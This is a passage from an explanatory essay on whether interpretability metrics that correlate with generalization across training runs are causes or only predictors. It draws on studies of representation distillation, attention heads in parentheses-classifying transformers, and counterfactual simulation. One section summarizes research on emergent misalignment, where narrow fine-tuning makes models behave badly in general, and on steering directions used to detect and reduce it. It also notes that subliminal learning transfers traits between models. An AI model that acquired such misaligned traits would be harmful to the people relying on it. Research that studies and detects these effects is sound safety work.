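Lower loss can also go with worse performance after fine-tuning. *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (Zeng, Hui and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 versions of a billion-weight language model in pairs. The version that was better at predicting the next token did better after fine-tuning in only 33% to 38% of pairs, depending on the kind of task, which is worse than chance. The versions differed in their data and training objective, and some had learned to fill in missing passages instead of predicting the next token. The objective is a likely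 common cause, since it could make next-token prediction worse and fine-tuning more successful.

### Supplying the true map

The probe gave Yang and Park some reason to suspect the representation, but they treated this evidence as correlational and intervened. They first used a learned formula to convert each city's true coordinates into 128 numbers, which they added to the network's activity whenever the city appeared, throughout pretraining and fine-tuning. Test accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.90.

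To test whether the added numbers helped just by marking each city as a distinct object, the researchers shuffled the coordinates among the cities, so that each city had a consistent but wrong position. Networks given these shuffled coordinates learned the task within the regions, with an accuracy of 0.87, but scored 0.17 on the test, the same as with no coordinates. The benefit therefore came from the correct geometry.

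This shows that a correct map is enough for good generalization in this setting. It doesn't show that differences between learned maps explain why some of the 278 runs did better, because no run learned a map this accurate on its own. The coordinates were also present from the start of pretraining, so the rest of the network trained with them in place.

### Copying the representation or the behavior

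The next experiment used maps that networks had learned for themselves. Yang and Park used representation distillation to copy them from one network (the teacher) into another (the recipient). The added loss was the squared distance between the two networks' layer-5 activity on the same text:

distillation loss = ‖h₅(recipient) − h₅(teacher)‖²

Unlike clamping, this does not require the researcher to know the correct output of each step. Yang and Park first trained the recipient with this loss on ordinary pretraining text, then continued to use the loss during fine-tuning. The teacher was one of the three best runs and had not learned the new task.

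For comparison, the same teacher's behavior was distilled by training the recipient to match the teacher's next-token probabilities. The table includes a third recipient, whose pretraining data had no statements mentioning both regions.

| Test accuracy | Poor run 1 | Poor run 2 | Regions kept apart in pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Behavior distilled | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
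| Behavior distilled, five times the weight | 0.11 | 0.10 | Not tested |
| Representation distilled | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.32 |

Behavior distillation did make the outputs more alike. In the first two recipients, agreement with the teacher on the most likely next token rose from 81% to 83% or 84%. Distilling a poor run toward its own earlier representation didn't raise its score above 0.205 either, so the gain doesn't come just from holding layer 5 steady.

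The result was most striking in the third recipient, where copying in a joint map produced generalization. Adding statements after pretraining that linked the two regions had not done so in any of 25 runs. The fine-tuning examples still kept the regions apart, so they could not have taught the network how to combine them.

The teacher's accuracy was between 0.40 and 0.50, so copying its representation closed only about half to three-fifths of the gap between good and poor runs for the first two recipients. The benefit also depended on keeping the distillation loss on during fine-tuning. When Yang and Park switched it off beforehand, one recipient peaked at 0.20 and fell back to 0.13, and the other reached only 0.10. These were single runs, but they suggest that ordinary fine-tuning quickly undoes the copied representation.

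The failure of behavior distillation may not generalize. Yang and Park connect it to subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a teacher's traits from seemingly unrelated outputs. They describe subliminal learning as working only when the teacher and student share a base model, but *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that it does not require the same initial weights, data or even architecture. Training on one run's outputs can therefore transfer more to another run than Yang and Park's comparison implies, even if it didn't transfer this ability.

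### Found runs and assigned representations

Yang and Park then distilled 274 teachers, one at a time, into copies of the same poor recipient. The recipient's accuracy was 0.07 without distillation and reached 0.32 with the best teachers. Across teachers, the recipient's accuracy correlated at 0.70 with a measure of how well the teacher generalized.

This is also a correlation across runs, but it is much better causal evidence than the earlier ones. In the first stage, the researchers measured existing runs, which differed in their representations but also in the weights of every other layer and in their training histories. Since seeds don't randomize mechanisms, any of these differences could have linked a metric to accuracy. In the second stage, the researchers assigned the representation by changing only the teacher, while the recipient's starting weights and the procedure stayed the same.

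In the earlier model of a common cause, A = 0.8T + cM + u, training progress (T) made the mechanism (M) correlate with accuracy (A) even when c was 0. Suppose a researcher could copy only M from each run into one recipient, whose own progress and other influences stay fixed at T₀ and u₀. Then

A(recipient) = 0.8T₀ + c × M(teacher) + u₀

If c = 0, the recipient is equally accurate with every teacher, and the correlation disappears. If its accuracy depends on the teacher, something it copied must cause the difference.

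The result of 0.70 is harder to interpret because teacher quality was measured with a different score from the one that defined good and poor runs. To measure teacher quality, Yang and Park fine-tuned every run again with a penalty on changes to its own layer-5 representation. Under ordinary fine-tuning, many poor runs fit the training examples by changing that representation. With the penalty, poor runs had difficulty fitting even the training examples, and accuracy within the regions ranged from 0.10 to 0.86.

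In a smaller experiment with 29 teachers and three recipients, gains again correlated with the teacher's score with the penalty, but their correlation with the teacher's ordinary score was −0.21. Fisher's method gives an interval of about −0.53 to 0.17 for that correlation, so a strong positive relationship is unlikely. Yang and Park explain that ordinary scores also depend on how much fine-tuning reshapes the representation. This is reasonable, but it makes the teacher experiment mainly evidence about how well a run can learn while keeping its representation, and weaker evidence about the sevenfold spread under ordinary fine-tuning.

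Every teacher improved the recipient at least a little, including the poor ones, so some of the gain probably doesn't depend on the teacher having a good map. Subramaniam, Mayo and colleagues (2024) found in *Training the Untrainable* that a network can benefit from matching the internal activity of an untrained network, so an untrained teacher would have been a useful control here. A general benefit of this kind could raise all 274 results, but it would not explain why better teachers produced larger gains.

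### Two language models

Yang and Park repeated the distillation experiment on a new task in Pythia models with 160 million and 410 million parameters, using the ten seeds per size that van der Wal and colleagues assembled. The fine-tuning text stated which city each of 400 invented people lived in and which country each city was in. For 240 of the people, it also included questions about which country they lived in. The models were then tested on the same question for the other 160, which required combining two facts they had learned separately. Chance accuracy was 5%.

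In the smaller model, the worst seed scored 22% after ordinary fine-tuning. Copying a stronger seed's activity at layer 10 of 12 raised this to 40%, while a control that used the worst seed's own original activity as the target reached 26%. Copying the stronger seed's activity at layer 2 did no better than the control.

In the larger model, the researchers used two teachers, two recipients, three layers and three strengths of the distillation loss. At layers 20 and 22 of 24, the recipients' accuracy rose from 28% and 37% to between 47% and 56%. The distilled runs had higher average accuracy than the matching control runs in all 24 combinations at these two layers, and in 22 of them every distilled run beat every control run. At layer 16, the teacher made little difference.

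An earlier attempt, which used a stronger loss at layers 8 and 12, did not beat the control anywhere. The researchers then tried deeper layers with a weaker loss. The later results are too consistent to be explained by this search over layers and loss strengths, but they support a claim only about particular layers and settings, not about copying representations in general.

Yang and Park chose as teachers the two seeds that did best when fine-tuned with the penalty on changing their representation. One of them scored only 30% after ordinary fine-tuning, about the same as the first recipient, yet both teachers raised that recipient to at least 47% at the deep layers. As in the city experiments, a run can have a useful representation and still make poor use of it under ordinary fine-tuning.

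### Which property of the representation?

Layer 5 is near the end of a six-layer network, so its activity reflects most of what the network has computed. Copying it may transfer the positions of the cities, the alignment of the two regions, and partial answers to the new task together. In the small model's terms, copying the layer transfers some of T along with M.

Distilling a whole layer is ambiguous in the same way as setting total cholesterol in a hypothetical example from Spirtes and Scheines's *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*. In the example, one type of cholesterol causes heart disease and another prevents it, so setting the total to a medium level can leave the risk at 10% or 80%, depending on which type makes up the total. An experiment on total cholesterol would give a valid result for the diet it used, but would not identify the type responsible.

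Yang and Park assigned whole representations, so measuring one property of each teacher, such as how well its two maps line up, would not settle the question. *Investigating causal mechanisms in randomised controlled trials* (Lee, Herbert and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar problem in a randomized trial of hand exercises for arthritis. Stronger grip appeared to account for a quarter of the benefit, but a factor that moderately affected both grip strength and hand function could have produced all of that apparent contribution.

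Yang and Park acknowledge that they did not find which property matters. Their geometric summaries hardly correlated with accuracy. The probe correlated better, but it measures whether the answer is readable, not what makes it readable. To investigate further, a researcher could alter a single property before copying. For example, they could rotate one region's map within a good teacher's representation, leave the distances inside each region unchanged, and check whether the recipient still learns to combine the two regions.

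## The case for correlation as prediction

Yang and Park's probe identified seven of the fifteen good runs before anyone knew which property of the representation mattered. Someone who only wants to choose a run may not need to know which property it is. A mechanism metric might be useful to them in the way a barometer is useful to sailors, since a falling barometer helps predict storms without causing them.

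*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* makes the most detailed case for this view. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues measured attention on familiar inputs and used it to predict how networks would behave on unfamiliar ones.

### Two rules that fit the same training data

The networks were small transformers that read a string of up to 40 parentheses and labeled it true or false. Two rules fit the training labels. Under the equal-count rule, a string is true if it has as many opening as closing parentheses. Under the nested rule, each closing parenthesis must also come after the opening parenthesis it matches.

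| String | Equal-count rule | Nested rule | Where such strings appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| ( ) | True | True | Training |
| ) ) | False | False | Training |
| ) ( | True | False | Out-of-distribution test only |

A network could learn either rule and get every training string right. The test used 1,000 strings of the third kind, and the researchers scored the network's answers by the nested rule. A network scores 100% if it rejects all of the strings and 0% if it accepts them all. The test only records which rule the network has learned, so a score of 0% is not a failure in itself.

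Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained 270 networks with one, two or three layers, two or four heads per layer, and three strengths of weight decay. They trained each of the 18 combinations 15 times, using five sets of initial weights and three data orders. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On unfamiliar strings, 66 scored exactly 0% and 28 scored 90% or more, so accuracy varied enough across runs to calculate a correlation.

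No one-layer network learned the nested rule. Eighteen of them, all trained without weight decay, scored about 55% because they judged unfamiliar strings by the first symbol alone. They can't have relied on that shortcut for familiar strings, since it would have mislabeled half of the false ones. The researchers suspect the shortcut is left over from early training and the networks suppress it only on familiar input. If so, ablations on familiar strings could easily miss it.

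### Heads that track nesting

The depth at any position is the number of opening parentheses so far minus the number of closing ones. The string "( ) ) (" has depths 1, 0, −1 and 0. A negative depth means a closing parenthesis has come too early. Every string in the unfamiliar test has a negative depth in at least one position.

The networks give their answer at a marker that ends the string, so the researchers examined where each head attends from that marker. A head tracks depth on a string if some threshold separates its attention to negative-depth positions from its attention to the others. On "( ) ) (", for example, attention weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1 would qualify, because only the third position has negative depth. A head counts as hierarchical if it tracks depth on at least 80% of the strings that contain both kinds of position. Almost all such heads belonged to one of two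 types:

- A negative-depth head attends more to positions with negative depth. The revised version of the paper calls it a violation-detecting head.
- A sign-matching head attends to negative-depth positions if the string ends at a negative depth, and to the other positions if it doesn't.

On "( ) ) )", which ends at −2, both types of head attend to the last two positions. On "( ) ) (", which ends at zero, a negative-depth head attends to the third position and a sign-matching head attends to the other three. No training string dips below zero and then ends at exactly zero, as this one does. On strings of this kind, a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on strings like those in training attended to negative depth.

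### How well the heads predict the rule

About half of the 180 networks with two or three layers had a hierarchical head, judged on familiar strings only. Of the networks with a head, 96% scored above 50% on the unfamiliar test. The published figures imply that a little under half of the networks without one also scored above 50%, which gives a correlation of about 0.55 between having a head and reaching that score. A head is therefore a reliable sign of the nested rule, but its absence is only weak evidence that a network lacks the rule.

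Depth and weight decay influence which rule a network learns, so they might explain the whole association. Comparing networks that share both settings checks this. In every such group whose scores fell on both sides of 50%, the median network without a hierarchical head scored no higher than the bottom quarter of networks with one. However, each group has only 30 networks, and the researchers report a statistically significant difference within only one group, the three-layer networks with the weaker of the two nonzero weight decays.

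They also tested predictors on networks not used to fit them. The score in the table is the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen network that follows the nested rule above a randomly chosen one that doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | All settings mixed | One depth and weight decay at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Has a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
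| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

With all settings mixed, the training settings predicted a network's rule better than its attention heads did. For the last column, the researchers held out all the networks with one combination of depth and weight decay and ranked them against one another. These networks differ only in width and seed, and width had no significant effect, so the training settings were bound to do little better than chance. The useful result in that column is the heads' score of 0.73, which means that they carry some information about differences between seeds.

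The five general statistics include the largest attention weight and the share of attention on the end of the string. None of them is defined in terms of nesting, yet they predicted slightly better than the heads did. This is not a problem if the goal is prediction, but it weakens any argument that the hierarchical pattern has a special connection to the rule.

### Flattening attention

To test whether the networks use these patterns, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues forced every head to attend equally to all earlier tokens. A transformer can in principle still apply the nested rule under this constraint.

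Flattening lowered accuracy on unfamiliar strings in networks with negative-depth heads, as expected if those heads help apply the rule, but raised it in networks with sign-matching heads. Both types of head predicted the nested rule about equally well, but negative-depth heads seem to support the rule, while sign-matching heads seem to interfere with it, like the harmful mechanism in the earlier linear model.

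Accuracy on this test is the share of strings that a network rejects, so an ablation that made a network reject everything would look like a conversion to the nested rule. Accuracy on familiar strings is evidence against this explanation. Half of those strings are true, so a network that rejected everything would get half of them wrong, but flattening reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.5% on average (0.6% in the revised paper).

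In the first version of the paper, the researchers acknowledge that flattening all the heads at once is a limitation. A sign-matching head may tend to occur alongside other heads that matter more, and the experiment can't separate their effects. They flattened every head because some networks have several heads of one type and others have none, so removing only the hierarchical heads would have treated the networks unequally. When they flattened one head at a time, the effects were smaller but in the same directions. Replacing each head's attention with its average pattern also gave the same result.

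For the main ablation result, the researchers classified heads by their behavior on unfamiliar strings. When they instead used behavior on familiar strings, which is all a forecaster would have, flattening tended to lower accuracy for both types of head. This may be partly because some heads behave differently on the two kinds of string. The heads used for prediction may therefore help the rule more than the main result suggests, and the clearest cases of suppression are heads that one can identify only by running the test on unfamiliar strings.

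Across networks, the effect of flattening on familiar strings correlated at only 0.24 with its effect on unfamiliar ones. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues infer that networks have backup mechanisms that work only on familiar input, and that an ablation with no effect on familiar data is therefore weak evidence against a mechanism. I would put more weight on the difference in size between the two effects than on the 0.24 correlation.

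 The effects on familiar strings were mostly around ten strings in a thousand, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything.

### A task where the heads did nothing measurable

The revised paper adds a second population of 79 language models that turn English statements into questions. In the training examples, the auxiliary verb that moves to the front is always both the first one in the sentence and the one in the main clause, so a rule based on either fits. The two rules give different questions for a sentence like "The dog that can bark does sleep". Moving the first auxiliary gives "Can the dog that bark does sleep?", and moving the main-clause auxiliary gives "Does the dog that can bark sleep?"

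These models shared essentially all their settings except the seed, so pooling can't explain a correlation among them. In 59 of the 79 models, at least one head in the first three layers attended to the main auxiliary on most familiar sentences. About 76% of those 59 favored the main-clause rule on unfamiliar sentences, compared with roughly 40% of the rest (implied by the published precision and recall).

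Ablating the heads changed the models' average score on unfamiliar sentences by less than one percentage point, and every model kept its perfect accuracy on familiar ones. The heads predicted the rule but had no measurable effect on it. Backups could be hiding an effect here too, as the researchers argue for the parentheses task, but the correlation is equally useful for forecasting either way.

### Twins, red hair and instrumentalism

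In the first version, the researchers compare their method to twin studies, which estimate the influence of genes by comparing identical with fraternal twins. They argue that editing a single gene can be less informative because it may disrupt unrelated processes. The revision instead uses the link between red hair and the response to painkillers. It also cites a case in which gene editing activated a tumor-suppressing protein, so experimenters unknowingly selected cells in which this activation was defective.

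The warning about interventions is fair, and it resembles the concern that ablation puts a network in a state it never normally reaches. But the twin analogy overstates the case for correlation. Twin studies rely on a known difference in how many genes identical and fraternal twins share, which makes them closer to a natural experiment than to a scatter plot of runs. Red hair is a better comparison, because doctors could use it to predict how a patient will respond to an anesthetic, even though we wouldn't expect dyeing the hair to change that response.

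The analogies rest on a philosophical position called instrumentalism. Instrumentalists hold that the purpose of a scientific theory is to predict what we observe, and that a term such as "quark" may be no more than a convenient variable. Realists hold that the terms of a good theory refer to things that exist. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues are instrumentalists about hierarchical attention. They are satisfied if the network's algorithm leaves traces from which a researcher can infer how the network will behave, whether or not hierarchical attention is its mechanism for nesting.

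Prediction is a coherent goal, and it doesn't require the heads to be causes. The predictions still need just as much evidence, because they have to hold for networks and inputs that nobody has checked. In this experiment, anyone with the 1,000 unfamiliar strings could have run them through the network instead. Internal predictors are worth using only when the unfamiliar inputs are unavailable, too expensive to label, or too varied to test.

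### Causal features as predictors

Huang, Tao and colleagues (not the Huang, Roth and colleagues who studied induction circuits) also want to predict behavior on unfamiliar inputs. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), they argue that the best predictors are causes of that behavior. They worked mainly with one language model of eight billion weights and predicted whether it would answer each prompt correctly.

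One of their tasks asks whether an item's price lies between two amounts. An algorithm for this compares the price with each limit and answers yes if it passes both comparisons. Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, uses such an algorithm in three steps:

1. Use interventions to find the part of the model's activity that holds an intermediate result, such as one of the comparisons. Moving this part from one prompt to another should change the answer in the way the algorithm predicts.
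2. For a new prompt, copy this part of the activity into several other prompts that the model answers correctly.
3. If their answers change as they should, predict that the model will also answer the new prompt correctly.

The researchers then altered the prompts with typos, other languages, new wording and similar changes. Counterfactual simulation was the best predictor in eight of the ten tests and improved on earlier methods by about 14% on average.

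That comparison varies both the features and the method. A cleaner comparison uses the same kind of linear probe on different parts of the activity. The table shows the average of the published scores for three tasks, on the same scale as before, where 0.5 is guessing. On the other two tasks, the first two probes gave almost identical results.

| Activity the probe reads | Familiar prompts | Altered prompts |
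|---|---|---|
| Causal variable | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Last token of the prompt | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Background activity outside the causal variable | 0.73 | 0.68 |

On familiar prompts, the probe performed about equally well whether it read the causal variable or the last token. On altered prompts, it did clearly better with the causal variable, which a researcher couldn't have predicted from familiar prompts alone. But of the three, the probe's performance fell least when it read the background activity. Features with no known causal role were not always more fragile, and in this case they were mostly weaker to begin with.

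A feature can also have a strong causal effect but predict correctness poorly. Huang, Tao and colleagues measured how often swapping a feature between prompts changed the answer as the algorithm predicted. Features that scored higher on this measure generally predicted correctness better, but some features in early layers had strong causal effects and were still poor predictors. The model probably computes these features easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly, much as every training run may learn a necessary mechanism. The researchers suggest considering both causal effect and predictive value, and preferring the more predictive of two features with similar causal effects.

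The two studies conflict less than their titles imply, because one compares training runs and the other compares prompts within a single model. Huang, Tao and colleagues also didn't test anything like a sign-matching head, which correlates with a behavior but works against it. Their results are good evidence that knowing the mechanism helps with prediction, though the parentheses networks are good evidence that it isn't always necessary.

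### From a correlated shift to a steering test

Research on unwanted traits in language models often uses correlation to find candidate mechanisms and intervention to test them. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compares GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning on correct or incorrect advice. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activity into separate features, and ranked the features by how much their activity had increased. They then steered the model with each of the top features and checked for misalignment. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) notes that shifts in activity "alone are only correlational" and describes a stricter screen. A feature passes only if adding it to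 the original model produces misalignment and subtracting it from the fine-tuned model reduces misalignment.

The two halves of that test can give different results. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports directions that separate aligned from misaligned activity in four families of models. Subtracting a direction from the fine-tuned models cut the unwanted behavior by 21 to 51 points, but adding it to the original models had little or no effect. Such a direction may be a good warning sign in models that went through this fine-tuning but give false alarms in others.

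Even a change of persona within one model can weaken a predictor. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* finds that a model represents the same trait, such as assertiveness, differently when a prompt gives it a different persona. Probes built from the model's default assistant persona may work less well on other personas, including unusual ones, where researchers would naturally want a warning.

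### When a non-causal predictor should fail

A metric that doesn't affect accuracy can predict it only as long as whatever links the two persists. That link should hold for new runs from the same training process, so choosing runs by the metric should work. In the earlier linear model, where c is the effect of the mechanism on accuracy, it works even for the harmful mechanism with c = −0.3. The 10% of runs with the highest metric values would average about 0.7 standard deviations above the mean in accuracy.

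The same model illustrates what happens when conditions change. In the third column below, training progress varies only half as much between runs, as it might if all runs were trained for longer. The last two columns compare the accuracy gain that the original correlation predicts for each extra unit of the metric with the gain from forcing the metric up by one unit.

| c | Original r | r with half the spread in progress | Expected gain | Actual gain |
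|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0 |
| −0.3 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.34 | −0.30 |

All three correlations shrink in the more uniform population, but the one for the helpful mechanism shrinks least. The drop from 0.85 to 0.73 among the parentheses networks is a milder example of the same effect, because networks that share their settings have fewer common causes that vary.

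Forcing the metric up is the most dangerous use of a non-causal predictor, because it directly breaks the metric's correlation with accuracy. Şahin and colleagues saw a version of this when they penalized prefix matching. The prefix-matching score fell, but the model kept copying in another way. Using the metric to choose among finished runs is much safer than training on it, because choosing doesn't change the networks.

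A new architecture can make a metric meaningless. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues also trained LSTMs, an older type of network that reads one token at a time and normally has no attention heads. Every LSTM scored above 60% on the unfamiliar strings. The rule "no hierarchical head, so probably not nested" would have been wrong about all of them, at least by the 50% mark used for the transformers.

Other predictors seem to hold across more settings. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) looked for warning signs in image classifiers instead of detailed mechanisms. Two measures of how a network arranges its representations of familiar images predicted poor performance on unfamiliar ones, across different architectures, optimizers and datasets. They did so more reliably than accuracy on familiar images. Testing across varied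 settings is the right way to support a non-causal predictor, though the results cover only the kinds of change the researchers tried. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting generalization failures as a significant challenge for interpretability.

Joshi and colleagues object to relying on predictive success alone. They are criticizing a pragmatic approach, set out by Nanda and others in 2025, that judges interpretability methods by results on well-chosen test tasks, but their objection also applies to using correlations for prediction. They argue that success on a test is evidence about other situations only if it rules out internal explanations that would pass the test and fail elsewhere. They cite probes that stopped working on new data and model edits that failed when someone rephrased the question. They accept that a method that merely works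 may be good enough for exploration, but argue that for safety-critical uses people need to know why it works and when it will stop working.

The objection is right that a correlation across runs can't supply that knowledge, but a causal result from familiar data doesn't automatically supply it either. Flattening attention barely affected the parentheses networks on familiar strings but substantially changed their behavior on unfamiliar ones. Joshi and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether their framework can predict failures in advance. Until someone does, users of either kind of predictor will have to check it on some runs and inputs from the new setting before they trust it there.
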